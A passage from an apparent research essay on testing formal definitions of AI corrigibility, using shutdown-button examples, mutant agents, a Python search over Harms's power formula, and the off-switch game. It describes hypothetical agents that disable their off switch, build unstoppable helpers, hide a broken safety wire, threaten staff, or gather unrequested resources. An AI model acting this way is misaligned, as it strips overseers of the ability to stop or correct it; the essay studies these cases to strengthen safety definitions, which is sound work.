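where do(*H* = 0) means that the modeller sets the request by hand, whatever the human would have done. They also define a weaker property, obedience "on distribution", as *P*(*S* ≠ 0, *H* = 0) = 0. This says that a request never goes unanswered, so an agent that never receives a request satisfies it emptily. The difference matters for existing designs. Under assumptions that Carey and Everitt list, utility indifference guarantees only the weaker property, while causal indifference guarantees full obedience.

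The event that the modeller forces has to come before anything the agent could have sabotaged. In the button example, if the modeller puts the button directly into its "pressed" state, an agent that disables its button shuts down like any other and passes the test. If the modeller instead forces the human's *decision* to press, the disabled button does nothing, the agent keeps working, and it fails the test, as it should.

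Carey and Everitt's condition on the human can also hold for empty reasons. They call a human vigilant if the human asks for shutdown whenever it is needed. If continuing is never worse than stopping, shutdown is never needed, so every human is vigilant, even one who is asleep. A model used to test this condition needs at least one situation in which the human ought to ask for shutdown.

### Building one example that satisfies every assumption

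A theorem's assumptions are also a condition, so the theorem is empty if they can never all hold. To rule this out, the modeller builds one example that satisfies all of them. Even a small example proves that the assumptions are consistent, because contradictory assumptions cannot all hold in any example.

Trying this on the five desiderata for corrigibility soon raises a question about the last, which tells the agent to pursue its normal goal as well as it can in all other respects. In the button example, the expected score on the job, leaving out any payment, is 5 for Work, 9 for Disable and 0 for Press. Three readings of the rule give different results:

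- If the agent must get the highest possible expected job score, it has to disable the button. The ban on preventing a press forbids this, so no agent can satisfy both.
- If the agent must act as though nobody will press the button, it should work, since working would then earn 10 and disabling would earn 9. Soares and colleagues use this reading when they argue that utility indifference satisfies the rule.
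- If the agent must do as well as possible *while meeting the other four desiderata*, it should again work.

A designer who offers a payment of 9 gets an agent that works, shuts down after a button press, and satisfies the whole list under either of the last two readings. But the example contains no helpers, so the rule about helpers holds only because it never applies. If the modeller adds a choice between an obedient helper and a disobedient one, and both cost the same, the agent can build the obedient one and still satisfy the whole list. The known conflict between the last two desiderata appears only when the obedient helper costs more, so a modeller who sets that extra cost to zero for convenience will miss it.

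Software can do some of this searching. Nitpick, a model finder in the proof assistant Isabelle, looks for small finite structures that satisfy a set of formulas. If it finds one, the formulas are consistent, but a failed search doesn't show that they are inconsistent, because the smallest such structure may be infinite or too large for the search. An automated theorem prover instead tries to derive a contradiction from the axioms. It makes sense to run both, because each can settle cases that the other leaves open.

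### The contradiction in Gödel's axioms

The best-known example of such a contradiction in philosophy comes from the logician Kurt Gödel's ontological argument, which derives God's existence from definitions and general principles alone. *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) tells its history. In spring 1970 Gödel met the logician Dana Scott at Princeton and asked him in confidence to preserve some notes, including a brief sketch of the argument, in case Gödel fell ill or died. Scott soon presented a slightly modified version in a seminar without permission, which he still regrets, and word spread quickly. A fuller manuscript dated 1970 later turned up among Gödel's papers.

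The argument takes one idea as basic, that of a "positive" property. In plain words, its main axioms and definitions are:

- For every property, either the property or its negation is positive, but not both.
- Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
- A being is God-like if it has every positive property.
- A property is an *essence* of a thing if it necessarily implies every property that the thing has.
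- A thing *exists necessarily* if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence.
- Necessary existence is positive.

In 2013, Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo were studying Gödel's ontological argument with Leo-II, an automated theorem prover that handles the expressive logic the argument needs, when it derived a contradiction from the axioms in the 1970 manuscript. *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* says nobody had noticed the contradiction since the manuscript appeared in the early 1970s. The prover's output was hard for people to follow and took a long time to understand and verify. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo eventually rebuilt the refutation in Isabelle.

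Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo trace the problem to the definition of essence, which does not require a thing to *have* its own essence. The contradiction then follows in four steps:

1. Consider an empty property, such as being different from oneself. Nothing can have it, so "anything with this property also has property *Q*" is vacuously true for every *Q*. The empty property therefore counts as an essence of everything.
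2. If a thing existed necessarily, something would have to have each of its essences, including the empty property. That is impossible, so nothing can exist necessarily.
3. Every positive property is possible, meaning that something could have it. An impossible property would necessarily imply every property, including its own negation. If it were positive, its negation would be positive too, which the axioms forbid.
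4. Necessary existence is positive, so something could exist necessarily. This contradicts step 2.

The contradiction therefore comes from a vacuous truth inside a definition. Asking for a witness, here a thing that has the empty property, would have exposed it.

Scott's version adds the missing requirement that a thing must have its own essence, and *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) confirms that this small change makes the axioms consistent. Benzmüller and Scott also tested a different repair, which leaves the definition of essence alone and changes what it means for one property to necessarily imply another. Both repaired versions are consistent, and Gödel's conclusion follows from each. People had to choose the repair, because the contradiction showed only that something had to change. The original version is inconsistent and the repaired ones are consistent whether "there is"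 covers only things that exist or all possible things. The Isabelle file for the original version, *Theory GoedelVariantHOML1*, is public, so anyone can rerun the check.

In a mailing-list discussion, the mathematician Timothy Chow called the inconsistency a minor, fixable bug. Benzmueller (2022), in *Odifreddi*, replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had found it before Leo-II did. Both points seem right. The repair takes one clause, but without it the axioms prove every statement, including that God does not exist. The long delay in finding it is a little less surprising because Scott's corrected version was the first to circulate, and many readers probably had it in mind.

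Showing that the axioms are consistent did not show that they express what Gödel meant. In the 1980s, the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had pointed out that they imply modal collapse, the unwelcome result that everything true is necessarily true. Several later versions of the argument try to avoid this. A model finder will not detect such a consequence unless someone thinks to test for it.

Like Gödel's argument, theories of corrigibility have a handful of axioms and short proofs, and they use everyday words such as "shutdown" and "incentive" in technical senses. Far fewer people have checked them than have checked Gödel's argument. Searching for a contradiction and searching for an example both take little work for a theory of this size.

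### Changing the agent instead of the formula

Ball and Kupferman contrast vacuity checks, which change only the specification, with coverage checks, which change only the system. A state of a model is covered if changing a variable's value in that state makes the specification false. If the specification stays true, it doesn't constrain that part of the system, and a real error there would go unnoticed. Coverage checking comes from software testing, where programmers plant small errors in a program to see whether their tests detect them. The altered versions are called mutants.

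For a theorem about agents, the natural mutants are bad agents. Testing with them would show that the clause about preserving the off switch in Nayebi's theorem is empty, because an agent that destroys its off switch also satisfies the clause.

The next table applies the five desiderata, read as rules of behaviour, to one good agent and five bad ones. The setting is the button example, except that the agent can also carry on after a press and can build a helper without lowering its score. The human decides to press half the time, and finishing the job is worth 10, or 9 if the agent disabled the button. An agent passes the last rule if its expected job score is at least 5, the good agent's score. "Empty" marks a pass in which the rule's condition never occurs.

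| Agent | Shuts down after a press | Does not prevent a press | Does not cause a press | Builds only obedient helpers | Pursues its job (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, builds an obedient helper, shuts down after a press | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass (5) |
| Disables the button | Empty | **Fail** | Pass | Empty | Pass (9) |
| Presses the button at once | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Empty | **Fail** (0) |
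| Builds an unstoppable helper | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass (10) |
| Is off from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Empty | **Fail** (0) |
| Carries on after a press | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Empty | Pass (10) |

The good agent is needed because a specification that no agent can satisfy would also reject every mutant. It needs a helper because without one, the rule about helpers would pass only because there was nothing to check.

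Each rule needs at least one mutant that fails only that rule. Otherwise, somebody could delete the rule without changing which mutants pass. The agent that carries on after a press fails only the shutdown rule, and no other agent in the table fails that rule. The agent that is off from the start fails only the rule about its job, so without that rule, a machine that never does anything would pass.

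The coin-toss agent of Soares and colleagues shows that the ban on causing a press is necessary. This agent builds an arm to press its button on tails, and only that ban rules it out. Its expected job score is 5 with or without the arm, because tails is worth nothing either way. The agent that presses its button at once does not show that the ban is necessary, because it fails two rules.

The agent that is off from the start also passes the shutdown rule, but only because it is always off. The human still presses half the time, and the agent is off when that happens, so a witness exists. The other replacement reveals the problem because replacing "a press occurs" with something that is always true turns the rule into "the agent is always off", which this agent also satisfies. A tool that checks only for a run with a press would miss this.

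Job scores are the wrong way to judge these agents, because three bad agents score higher than the good one, each by avoiding shutdown.

Utility indifference can produce the agent with the unstoppable helper. Suppose that a disobedient helper gets the whole job done, worth 10, and that an obedient one takes slightly longer, which makes the result worth 9.9. After a press, the shutdown utility is 0 if the helper stops and −1,000 if it keeps running. The press remains possible but uncertain, so the 2015 formula for the correction is well defined:

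| Helper | Value without a press | Shutdown utility after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 − 0 = 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Disobedient | 10 | −1,000 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 | 10 |

The correction cancels the whole penalty, so the agent builds the disobedient helper. It would do so even if the penalty were a million. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent will accept any loss in its shutdown utility for any gain in its normal utility, however small.

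Fixed agents like those in the first table can test only rules of behaviour. The original wording concerns incentives, so testing it requires changing the utilities and solving the model again. The button example does this with payments of 0, which creates an incentive to disable the button, and 11, which creates an incentive to press it.

Another mutant shows that the list itself is missing a requirement. This agent does its job, notices that the wire to its button has corroded, and says nothing. It passes all five rules because it has neither prevented nor caused a press, builds no helpers, and would shut down if a signal arrived. But earlier in the same paper, Soares and colleagues informally describe a corrigible agent as one that tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. The formal list omits this requirement. Carey and Everitt's forced request would catch this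 agent, because the request would not lead to a shutdown.

The modeller can also change the human in the model. Carey and Everitt discuss a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving misleading instructions, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It shuts down whenever it should, so it looks safe. They then replace the user with one who only wants the chatbot to obey. The user's expected utility falls to −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot had shut down. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to staying safe under every such change that does not make the user less vigilant.

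### The same agents under rival definitions

Researchers disagree about which agents a definition should reject. Thornley wants agents that shut down when somebody presses the button, do not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Carey and Everitt require obedience, a vigilant human, and caution, meaning that shutting the agent down has an expected value of at least zero. Thorstad requires an agent to shut down on request in certain circumstances, not to try to prevent such requests, and otherwise to pursue goals competently. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* proposes a design, so the test there is whether a system that can reach its off switch uses it quickly and with little effect on the world, as the proposal intends.

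The table assumes that Thorstad's circumstances include the whole example and that being off is worth zero to the human.

| Agent | Thornley | Carey and Everitt | Thorstad | *Shutdown Safety Valves* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the button | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Presses the button at once | Fail | Pass | Fail, but only for doing no work | Pass |
| Builds an unstoppable helper | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
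| Is off from the start | Fail, for doing no work | Pass | Fail, for doing no work | Pass |
| Carries on after a press | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Everybody agrees that an agent should not disable its shutdown button or carry on after the button is pressed. A formal version of any of these definitions would be wrong if it accepted an agent that did either.

The agent with the unstoppable helper satisfies Thornley's and Thorstad's definitions because both are deliberately narrow. Thornley notes that corrigibility, unlike his own notion, also covers the agent's helpers and the repair of the button. Thorstad likewise sets aside whether safety measures are preserved as the system evolves. The narrower scope would lead to a mistake only if someone took a proof of Thornley's property as a proof of corrigibility. The boundary between an agent's own conduct and its helpers' is also hard to draw,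 since Thornley says an agent could prevent its own shutdown by copying itself to new servers, and a helper might be such a copy.

An agent that is always off satisfies Carey and Everitt's definition, but this is harmless in their algorithm, which picks the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the definition. The reward therefore gives the agent an incentive to work.

Researchers disagree about whether they want an agent to press its own shutdown button. Thornley and Soares and colleagues consider an agent that does so defective. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, so an agent that works well and presses the button only when it foresees a disaster would satisfy Thorstad's definition but not Thornley's. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, goes further and argues for building agents that want to shut down. Such an agent would press its off-button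 if it had access to it, and the shutdown would warn people that the system had become able to escape their control. A model can't settle this disagreement, but it can produce the run in dispute.

A small change to the agent makes the disagreement an error again. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that badly wants to shut down, but cannot reach its button, might do deliberate harm to make people press it. Suppose an agent finishes its job, worth 10, and then threatens the staff until they press the button, which does 4 units of harm. Thornley's ban on causing a press rules out this agent. Carey and Everitt's caution condition does not, because the expected value with shutdown is still 6. Nor does Thorstad's wording, unless threatening people counts as incompetence. Goldstein thinks manipulation is a less serious danger than Soares and colleagues suggest, but none of them wants an agent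 like this. Thorstad dropped the ban with catastrophes in mind, but a narrower exception would cover those cases by letting an agent cause its own shutdown only to avert a catastrophe and only by honest means.

Mutants are just as useful for choosing the wording of a goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* notes that an AI told to press its shutdown button might find a way to press it without shutting down, while an AI told to be shut down might destroy the world to achieve this. "Press the button and thereby shut down" rules out both. It still allows the AI to release other powerful systems first to make sure that it stays off, so the proposal also asks for a quick and graceful shutdown.

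Which mutants are relevant depends on what the definition is for. Thornley calls an agent "shutdown-averse" only if it would *deterministically* choose to prevent a press of its shutdown button. This strict standard makes Thornley's theorem stronger, because the theorem aims to show that many agents behave badly. But a designer who proved that an agent is "not shutdown-averse" would have proved very little, since an agent that disables its button 99% of the time also meets that description.

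Thorstad is mainly concerned with a version of the definition that applies only when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Nothing catastrophic can happen in the button example, so the requirements to obey requests and not to prevent them never apply there. The agent that disables its button would then satisfy the whole definition, with a job score of 9. A model for testing this version needs at least one state in which letting the agent continue would be catastrophic, and a human who asks it to stop.

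## Searching small cases for harmful behaviour that a definition rewards

A mutant tests a definition against a failure that somebody has already imagined, but an exhaustive search can also find failures that nobody has thought of. The modeller fixes a small number of participants, situations and outcomes, and a program tries every behaviour within those limits. If the definition is a property, the program looks for a behaviour that violates it. If the definition is a score for the agent to maximise, the program lists the behaviours with the highest score and a person reads them.

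The limits have to be tight because the number of possible policies grows quickly. Searching small cases is therefore useful only if most errors show up in some small case, an assumption called the small-scope hypothesis. According to itdojp's *Introduction to Lightweight Formal Methods*, a search that finds no errors guarantees nothing beyond the chosen limits unless some such argument supports it.

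The hypothesis is plausible because a design flaw usually involves only a few parts. Impersonation, for example, takes an impostor, somebody to imitate and somebody to fool. Two cases from network engineering show the extent to which this is true.

### An impostor in a three-message protocol

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers on a network confirm each other's identity. Each computer has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and a secret key, which it alone can use to decrypt the message. The protocol also uses nonces, which are random numbers made for a single use. Without the steps that fetch the keys, it has three messages:

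1. A sends B a nonce, *N*<sub>a</sub>, and A's name, encrypted for B.
2. B sends back *N*<sub>a</sub> and a new nonce, *N*<sub>b</sub>, encrypted for A.
3. A sends back *N*<sub>b</sub>, encrypted for B.

Only B can read message 1, so whoever returns *N*<sub>a</sub> should be B. Only A can read message 2, so whoever returns *N*<sub>b</sub> should be A. In 1989 Needham, Michael Burrows and Martin Abadi published a formal analysis that included a proof of the protocol. Lowe points out in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* that the proof was wrong. He had first reported an attack in 1995, 17 years after the protocol appeared.

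Lowe's model has one initiator and one responder, each able to take part in a single run, plus an intruder. The intruder is an ordinary user of the network who can also overhear, intercept and replay messages, and send new ones containing any nonce it has learned. The model assumes that encryption is unbreakable. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, gives the usual reason for this assumption, that no protocol could be secure without it.

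FDR, a model checker, then compared every sequence of events in this model with the sequences that a specification allows. One specification required that A complete a session with B only if B had taken part, and the protocol passed. The mirror-image specification required that B complete a session with A only if A had been trying to reach B. FDR found a sequence that violates it:

1. A starts an ordinary session with the intruder, sending *N*<sub>a</sub> encrypted for the intruder.
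2. The intruder decrypts the message, encrypts it again for B, and sends it to B under A's name.
3. B replies with *N*<sub>a</sub> and *N*<sub>b</sub>, encrypted for A. The intruder intercepts the reply but cannot read it.
4. The intruder forwards it to A unchanged, as if it were the intruder's own reply.
5. A finds *N*<sub>a</sub> inside, as expected, and returns *N*<sub>b</sub> encrypted for the intruder.
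6. The intruder sends *N*<sub>b</sub> to B, who now believes that A is on the line.

The intruder doesn't need to break the encryption, because A does the decrypting. The repair is to put B's name inside message 2, so that at step 4 A sees B's name where it expected the intruder's and stops.

FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in the small model, and its checks typically took less than two minutes. Lowe then proved by hand that adding more computers or more runs would not allow a new attack. To impersonate A, for example, the intruder needs *N*<sub>b</sub>, which only A can extract from B's message. A will do so only in a run where A believes it is talking to B, so two runs are enough for any such attack. The proof establishes the small-scope hypothesis for this protocol, but it assumes, among other things, that the intruder cannot cut an encrypted message into usable pieces, which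 some ways of encrypting long messages allow.

The attack also depends on Lowe's decision to let the intruder take part as a legitimate user. It begins when A willingly opens a session with the intruder, so a search of a model where the intruder was only an outsider would not have found it, however many runs the model covered.

### Broken rings in Chord

Chord is a method for spreading a table of data over many computers without a central controller. Each computer, or member, has a numerical identifier, and the members form a ring in identifier order. Each member keeps a pointer to the next member, called its successor, and a list of further successors in case that one fails. Computers join and fail all the time, so the members regularly run a repair procedure on the ring.

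The 2001 paper that introduced Chord listed "provable correctness" among the protocol's distinguishing features, and ten years later the paper won an award for lasting influence. In 2012 Zave tested that claim in *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord*, with an Alloy model of about 100 lines. Chord is correct if its ring of computers eventually repairs itself once no more computers join or fail. Zave found that no published version is correct under the Chord papers' own assumptions about failures.

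One of those papers lists invariants, which are properties that should hold at every moment. Zave turned them into seven formal statements and found that none of them always holds in the 2001 version of the protocol. Three are useful but not necessary, because the protocol can eventually repair the damage when they fail. The other four are necessary, because some damage is permanent if any of them fails. Stating the invariants formally exposed problems even before the search. For example, one was so unclear that it could be read as often false, true by definition, or a repeat of another.

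The shortest counterexample to describe starts with two members, 25 and 60. Each has the other as its successor and itself as its second successor.

1. Computer 31 joins between 25 and 60, and computer 19 joins between 60 and 25.
2. Member 25 now has 31 as its successor, and member 60 has 19. Neither has updated its second successor yet.
3. Computers 31 and 19 both fail.
4. Members 25 and 60 fall back on their second successors, which are themselves.

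There are now two rings of one member each, and nothing in the protocol ever joins them again.

Zave found this sequence partly by hand, because Alloy could handle networks of five to eight members but only sequences of fewer than five events, and a typical counterexample has about 20. She used Alloy to check whether a single event could break a proposed invariant, then adjusted the invariant and tried again. When repeated adjustments stopped making progress, she worked backwards by hand from a broken ring to a normal starting state, and used Alloy to confirm that every step was legal. A counterexample can therefore involve few members but many events. The model checker that found Amazon's 35-step database error is better suited to long sequences, though properties about the shape of a network are harder to state in such tools. In a later comparison, Zave reported the surprising result that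 Alloy may be the better choice for verifying some network protocols.

Zave writes that experience has shown that analysing small systems reveals most problems, and that the evidence is strongest for symmetrical systems such as rings. The published claim of correctness was false, but it is less clear how much the errors mattered in practice. David Wetherall's public review of Zave's paper notes that working systems may have other ways to deal with a broken ring, such as restarting isolated computers.

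### Harms's formula for power

Lowe and Zave each had a separate statement of what the system should do. A formula that *defines* good behaviour is harder to check, because whatever maximises it is good by definition. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published such a formula.

Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, argues that developers of advanced AI should make corrigibility its only goal. As part of this work he proposed a mathematical measure of corrigibility on 9 June 2024. He warned that it was certainly wrong somewhere and that nobody should train an AI on it. Its core is a definition of how much power a person has. The idea is that people have power over something if their values shape it *through their actions*:

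power(*x*) = E[*v*(*d*)] − E[*v*(*d′*)]

- *x* is the environment, including the AI.
- *v* and *v′* are two value functions, drawn independently from a fixed distribution *Q*. A value function gives every outcome a number.
- *d* is the outcome for a person whose true values are *v′* but who acts like someone with values *v*. In symbols, *a* ~ *P*(*A* | *x*, *v*) and *d* ~ *P*(*D* | *x*, *v′*, *a*).
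- *d′* is the outcome for the same person acting on their true values: *a′* ~ *P*(*A* | *x*, *v′*) and *d′* ~ *P*(*D* | *x*, *v′*, *a′*).

The value function *v* scores both outcomes. Power is high if acting like someone with values *v* produces an outcome that *v* scores highly, even when the person's true values are different.

Harms explains this odd construction with the example of a queen who orders dinner. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and she orders her favourite 90% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, her power is about 31. With perfectly obedient servants, it rises to about 57. If the servants ignore her orders and serve whatever her face shows she wants, she always gets pizza, but her power is zero because her orders make no difference. The formula also gives zero if an AI forces everyone to order pizza. These are sensible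 answers to cases that simpler definitions get wrong.

The distribution *Q* is fixed in advance for a similar reason. If the formula used people's actual values, an AI could raise the score by changing those values, for example by making them more random.

To see what an AI would do with this formula, suppose that people's actions reveal exactly which values they are acting on, and that the AI fully controls the outcome. The AI's policy is then a function *f*(true values, values acted on), and the formula becomes

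power = E[*v*(*f*(*v′*, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*v′*, *v′*))]

Harms expected the best policy to be obedience, meaning that the AI always delivers what is best by the values the person acted on. To make the added term large, the AI has to satisfy *v*, which it learns from the person's action. To make the subtracted term small, it would have to choose something that *v* ranks low, but in that term it learns only *v′*, so it seems unable to aim at *v*. Disobeying the person's actions would also seem to risk lowering the added term.

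The argument fails because the AI can compare its two inputs. If the true values and the values acted on differ, it obeys, which makes the added term large. If they match, it makes the world as bad as possible by almost every value function, which it can do without knowing *v* because some outcomes are terrible by nearly everyone's standards. The harm doesn't count against the AI when *v* and *v′* are equal, because the two terms then cancel.

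In real use, people's actions normally match their values, so the AI would be obedient only in situations that hardly ever occur and would ruin the world in the rest. The other parts of the measure don't prevent this. Harms multiplied the gain in power by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls if the AI changes people's values, but an AI can ruin the world without changing those values.

Harms published the correction on 19 November 2025, more than 17 months after publishing the formula, and added a note to the original series that the formalism had "failed catastrophically". He found the error while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. No researcher who had read the work seemed to have noticed it. In the series, Harms thanks nine people for feedback or collaboration, including Nate Soares, the lead author of the 2015 corrigibility paper, but they may have paid little attention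 to the mathematics. Harms says that few people scrutinised it and that, to his knowledge, no colleague at his institute vetted the formalism seriously.

He had nearly found the problem in 2024. In the original post, he observed that an AI could raise the score by making worlds arranged for one set of values look bad according to the others, and he said that this needed more thought.

### All 81 policies

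A very small model is enough to find the error. It has two equally likely value functions and three outcomes:

| Outcome | Worth to *v*<sub>1</sub> | Worth to *v*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | −10 | −10 |

The policy has four situations to cover, since the true values can be *v*<sub>1</sub> or *v*<sub>2</sub> and so can the values acted on. With three possible outcomes in each, there are 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 policies. This program tries them all:

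```python
from itertools import product

worth = {"A": (1, 0), "B": (0, 1), "C": (-10, -10)}
situations = [(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1)]  # (true, acted on)

def power(f):
    return sum(worth[f[w, v]][v] - worth[f[w, w]][v]
               for v in (0, 1) for w in (0, 1)) / 4

policies = [dict(zip(situations, choice))
            for choice in product("ABC", repeat=4)]
best = max(power(f) for f in policies)
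for f in policies:
    if power(f) == best:
        print(best, f)
```

It prints a single policy, which scores 5.5. The policy chooses C whenever the true values and the values acted on agree, and obeys whenever they differ.

The same result is easy to derive by hand. There are four equally likely pairs of *v* and *v′*. If the two are equal, the pair adds nothing. If *v* is *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v′* is *v*<sub>2</sub>, the pair adds *v*<sub>1</sub>(*f*(*v*<sub>2</sub>, *v*<sub>1</sub>)) − *v*<sub>1</sub>(*f*(*v*<sub>2</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>)). The remaining pair is the same with the numbers swapped. Each situation therefore appears exactly once, and its outcome adds the following amount to the total:

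| True values | Values acted on | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v*<sub>1</sub> | *v*<sub>1</sub> | 0 | −1 | **10** |
| *v*<sub>1</sub> | *v*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | **1** | −10 |
| *v*<sub>2</sub> | *v*<sub>1</sub> | **1** | 0 | −10 |
| *v*<sub>2</sub> | *v*<sub>2</sub> | −1 | 0 | **10** |

A policy's score is the average of its numbers across the four rows. The obedient policy picks A, B, A and B from top to bottom, so it scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. The policy that takes the largest number in each row picks C, B, A and C, so it scores (10 + 1 + 1 + 10) / 4 = 5.5. No other policy ties with it, because each row has a single largest number. The obedient policy ranks 25th out of 81, and every policy above it chooses C in at least one of the two situations where the person acts on their true values.

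The result holds even if C is less bad than −10. Any outcome worth less than 0 to both value functions beats obedience in the rows where the values agree.

This depends on C being in the model. With only A and B there are 16 policies, and obedience is the best of them. The AI's worst action by *v*<sub>2</sub> is then the one *v*<sub>1</sub> ranks highest, so ruin and obedience look the same.

The search also has to include policies that respond to a person's true values, because a search restricted to the behaviour its author has in mind will tend to confirm what the author already believes. In 2024 Harms reasoned that the AI's response would depend only on the person's action. There are 9 policies of that kind, and if the program tries only those, obedience again comes first with 0.5.

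The queen's dinner example could not have revealed the error either. Each food's value is equally likely to be any whole number from −100 to 100, so every food is worth 0 on average. The subtracted term, averaged over all possible queens, is therefore 0 whatever the servants do, and they have nothing to gain by serving a bad meal. The example could have revealed the error if it had included one poisonous dish that everybody rates at −100.

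### Testing the repairs

Harms discussed two ways to repair the formula. One drops the subtracted term and maximises only E[*v*(*f*(*v′*, *v*))]. The other draws a third value function, *v*\*, to stand for the true values in the subtracted term, which gives E[*v*(*f*(*v′*, *v*))] − E[*v*(*f*(*v*\*, *v′*))]. The AI then gains nothing from checking whether the true values match the action. A reader's suggestion amounts to a third repair, which subtracts only half of the original term.

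The model of 81 policies gives these scores:

| Policy | Original formula | No subtraction | Third value function | Half subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the action | 0.5 | **1** | **0.5** | **0.75** |
| Chooses C when the values agree, otherwise obeys | **5.5** | −4.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ignores the action and serves the true values | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always chooses C | 0 | −10 | 0 | −5 |

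The highest score among all 81 policies is in bold. Under all three repairs, obedience alone gets the highest score, so a modeller who stopped here would accept any of them. The repairs give different results in slightly larger models.

Half subtraction fails with three value functions instead of two. Suppose that each has a different favourite outcome, worth 1 to it and 0 to the others, and that C is still worth −10 to all three. When the true values and the values acted on agree, the favourite outcome adds 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 to the total, while C adds −10 + ½ × 30 = 5, so the AI again ruins the world. With two value functions, C adds only −10 + ½ × 20 = 0, which is why the smaller model showed no problem. The error first appears one size above the smallest interesting case, so it makes sense to increase each limit by at least one before trusting a search that finds no problem.

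Drawing a third value function still works after that change, but it fails when the model has more outcomes. In the model with two value functions, this formula scores each situation in proportion to the outcome's worth by the values the person acts on minus its worth by the other values. A scores 1 when the person acts on *v*<sub>1</sub>, and C scores 0. Now add an outcome D, worth −1 to *v*<sub>1</sub> and −10 to *v*<sub>2</sub>, and its mirror image E. When the person acts on *v*<sub>1</sub>, D scores −1 + 10 = 9, so the AI chooses it. The best of the 625 policies now scores 4.5, compared with 0.5 for obedience, and it leaves everyone with an outcome worth −1 to them instead of 1. The AI chooses outcomes that harm people because those outcomes are even worse by the values they don't hold. Harms disliked this repair because it keeps the minus sign, and the larger model supports his objection.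 Whenever a formula rewards the *difference* a person's choice makes, an AI can raise its score by making the alternatives worse.

Dropping the subtraction removes this danger. Each choice then affects the score only through how good it is by the values people acted on, so when the action reveals those values, the highest-scoring policy is to obey, in a model of any size. But the formula no longer measures power. It gives 0.5 to an AI that ignores people's actions and reads their minds, while the original formula correctly gave 0.

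Harms's main worry about this repair was that people's actions can be ambiguous. If most values would favour an AI with more resources, the AI might gather them without being asked until the person's wishes became clear. An easy test is to have the person mumble half the time, so that the action reveals nothing, and to add an outcome G, worth 0.9 under both value functions, in which the AI gathers resources for later use. After a clear instruction the AI still obeys, because the requested outcome is worth 1. After a mumble, A and B are each worth 0.5 on average, so the AI chooses G. Harms concluded that it was best to discard the formalism except as a cautionary tale.

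### Reading the winning policy

Under the original formula, the ruinous policy scores 11 times higher than obedience. The program prints only a number and four letters, so a person has to notice that C is the terrible outcome and that the AI chooses it in the two normal situations, where people act on their own values.

The program can do part of this work. It can report how the person fares under the winning policy when they act on their true values (−10 here, compared with 1 under obedience). This figure is useful because the policy was not chosen to maximise it. In a larger model, where nobody could read the whole policy, the program can list only the situations in which the winning policy departs from the behaviour the author expected. Both checks require the author to write down what they expected before running the search.

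Harms argued in 2024 that people are better at spotting subtle incorrigibility in a concrete setting than at writing an equation that rules it out. The toy problem that exposed his own error supports this claim, though people will not always agree on which behaviour is incorrigible. In that problem, an AI that gathers resources after a mumbled instruction scores 0.9 under both value functions, which is close to the maximum. Someone who cares only about outcomes might accept that policy, but Harms considers it incorrigible because nobody asked the AI to gather resources.

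## Changing the assumptions of the off-switch game and running it again

A theorem covers only the cases that satisfy its assumptions. A model that can be run also shows what happens just outside them:

1. List every assumption of the theorem, including those hidden in the definitions.
2. Turn each one into a parameter, with one setting that matches the theorem.
3. Vary the parameters one at a time, and then in pairs.
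4. Record the value at which the conclusion first fails.

In this section, the assumptions change and the agent always picks its best action. The earlier searches for harmful behaviour kept the formula fixed and tried every policy.

### Why an uncertain robot waits

The off-switch game suits this treatment because it is tiny and has many published variants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind, worth *U* to the human, and three choices:

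- Act: bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch, and get *U*.
- Switch itself off, and get 0.
- Wait: tell the human about the plan. The human either allows it, for *U*, or switches the robot off, for 0.

A rational human who knows *U* allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore yields the better of *U* and 0 in every case, while acting always yields *U* and switching off always yields 0. So waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that *U* could be positive or negative. In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

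Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*.

The result depends on a link between the human's decision and *U*. In the three-action button example, the human pressed with probability ½ whatever the agent was about to do. Such a press carries no information about *U*, so waiting for it can never be strictly better than the better of the other two choices.

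### Varying the human's mistakes and the robot's confidence

Suppose the action is worth +5 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 on average. Waiting for a rational human yields 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.

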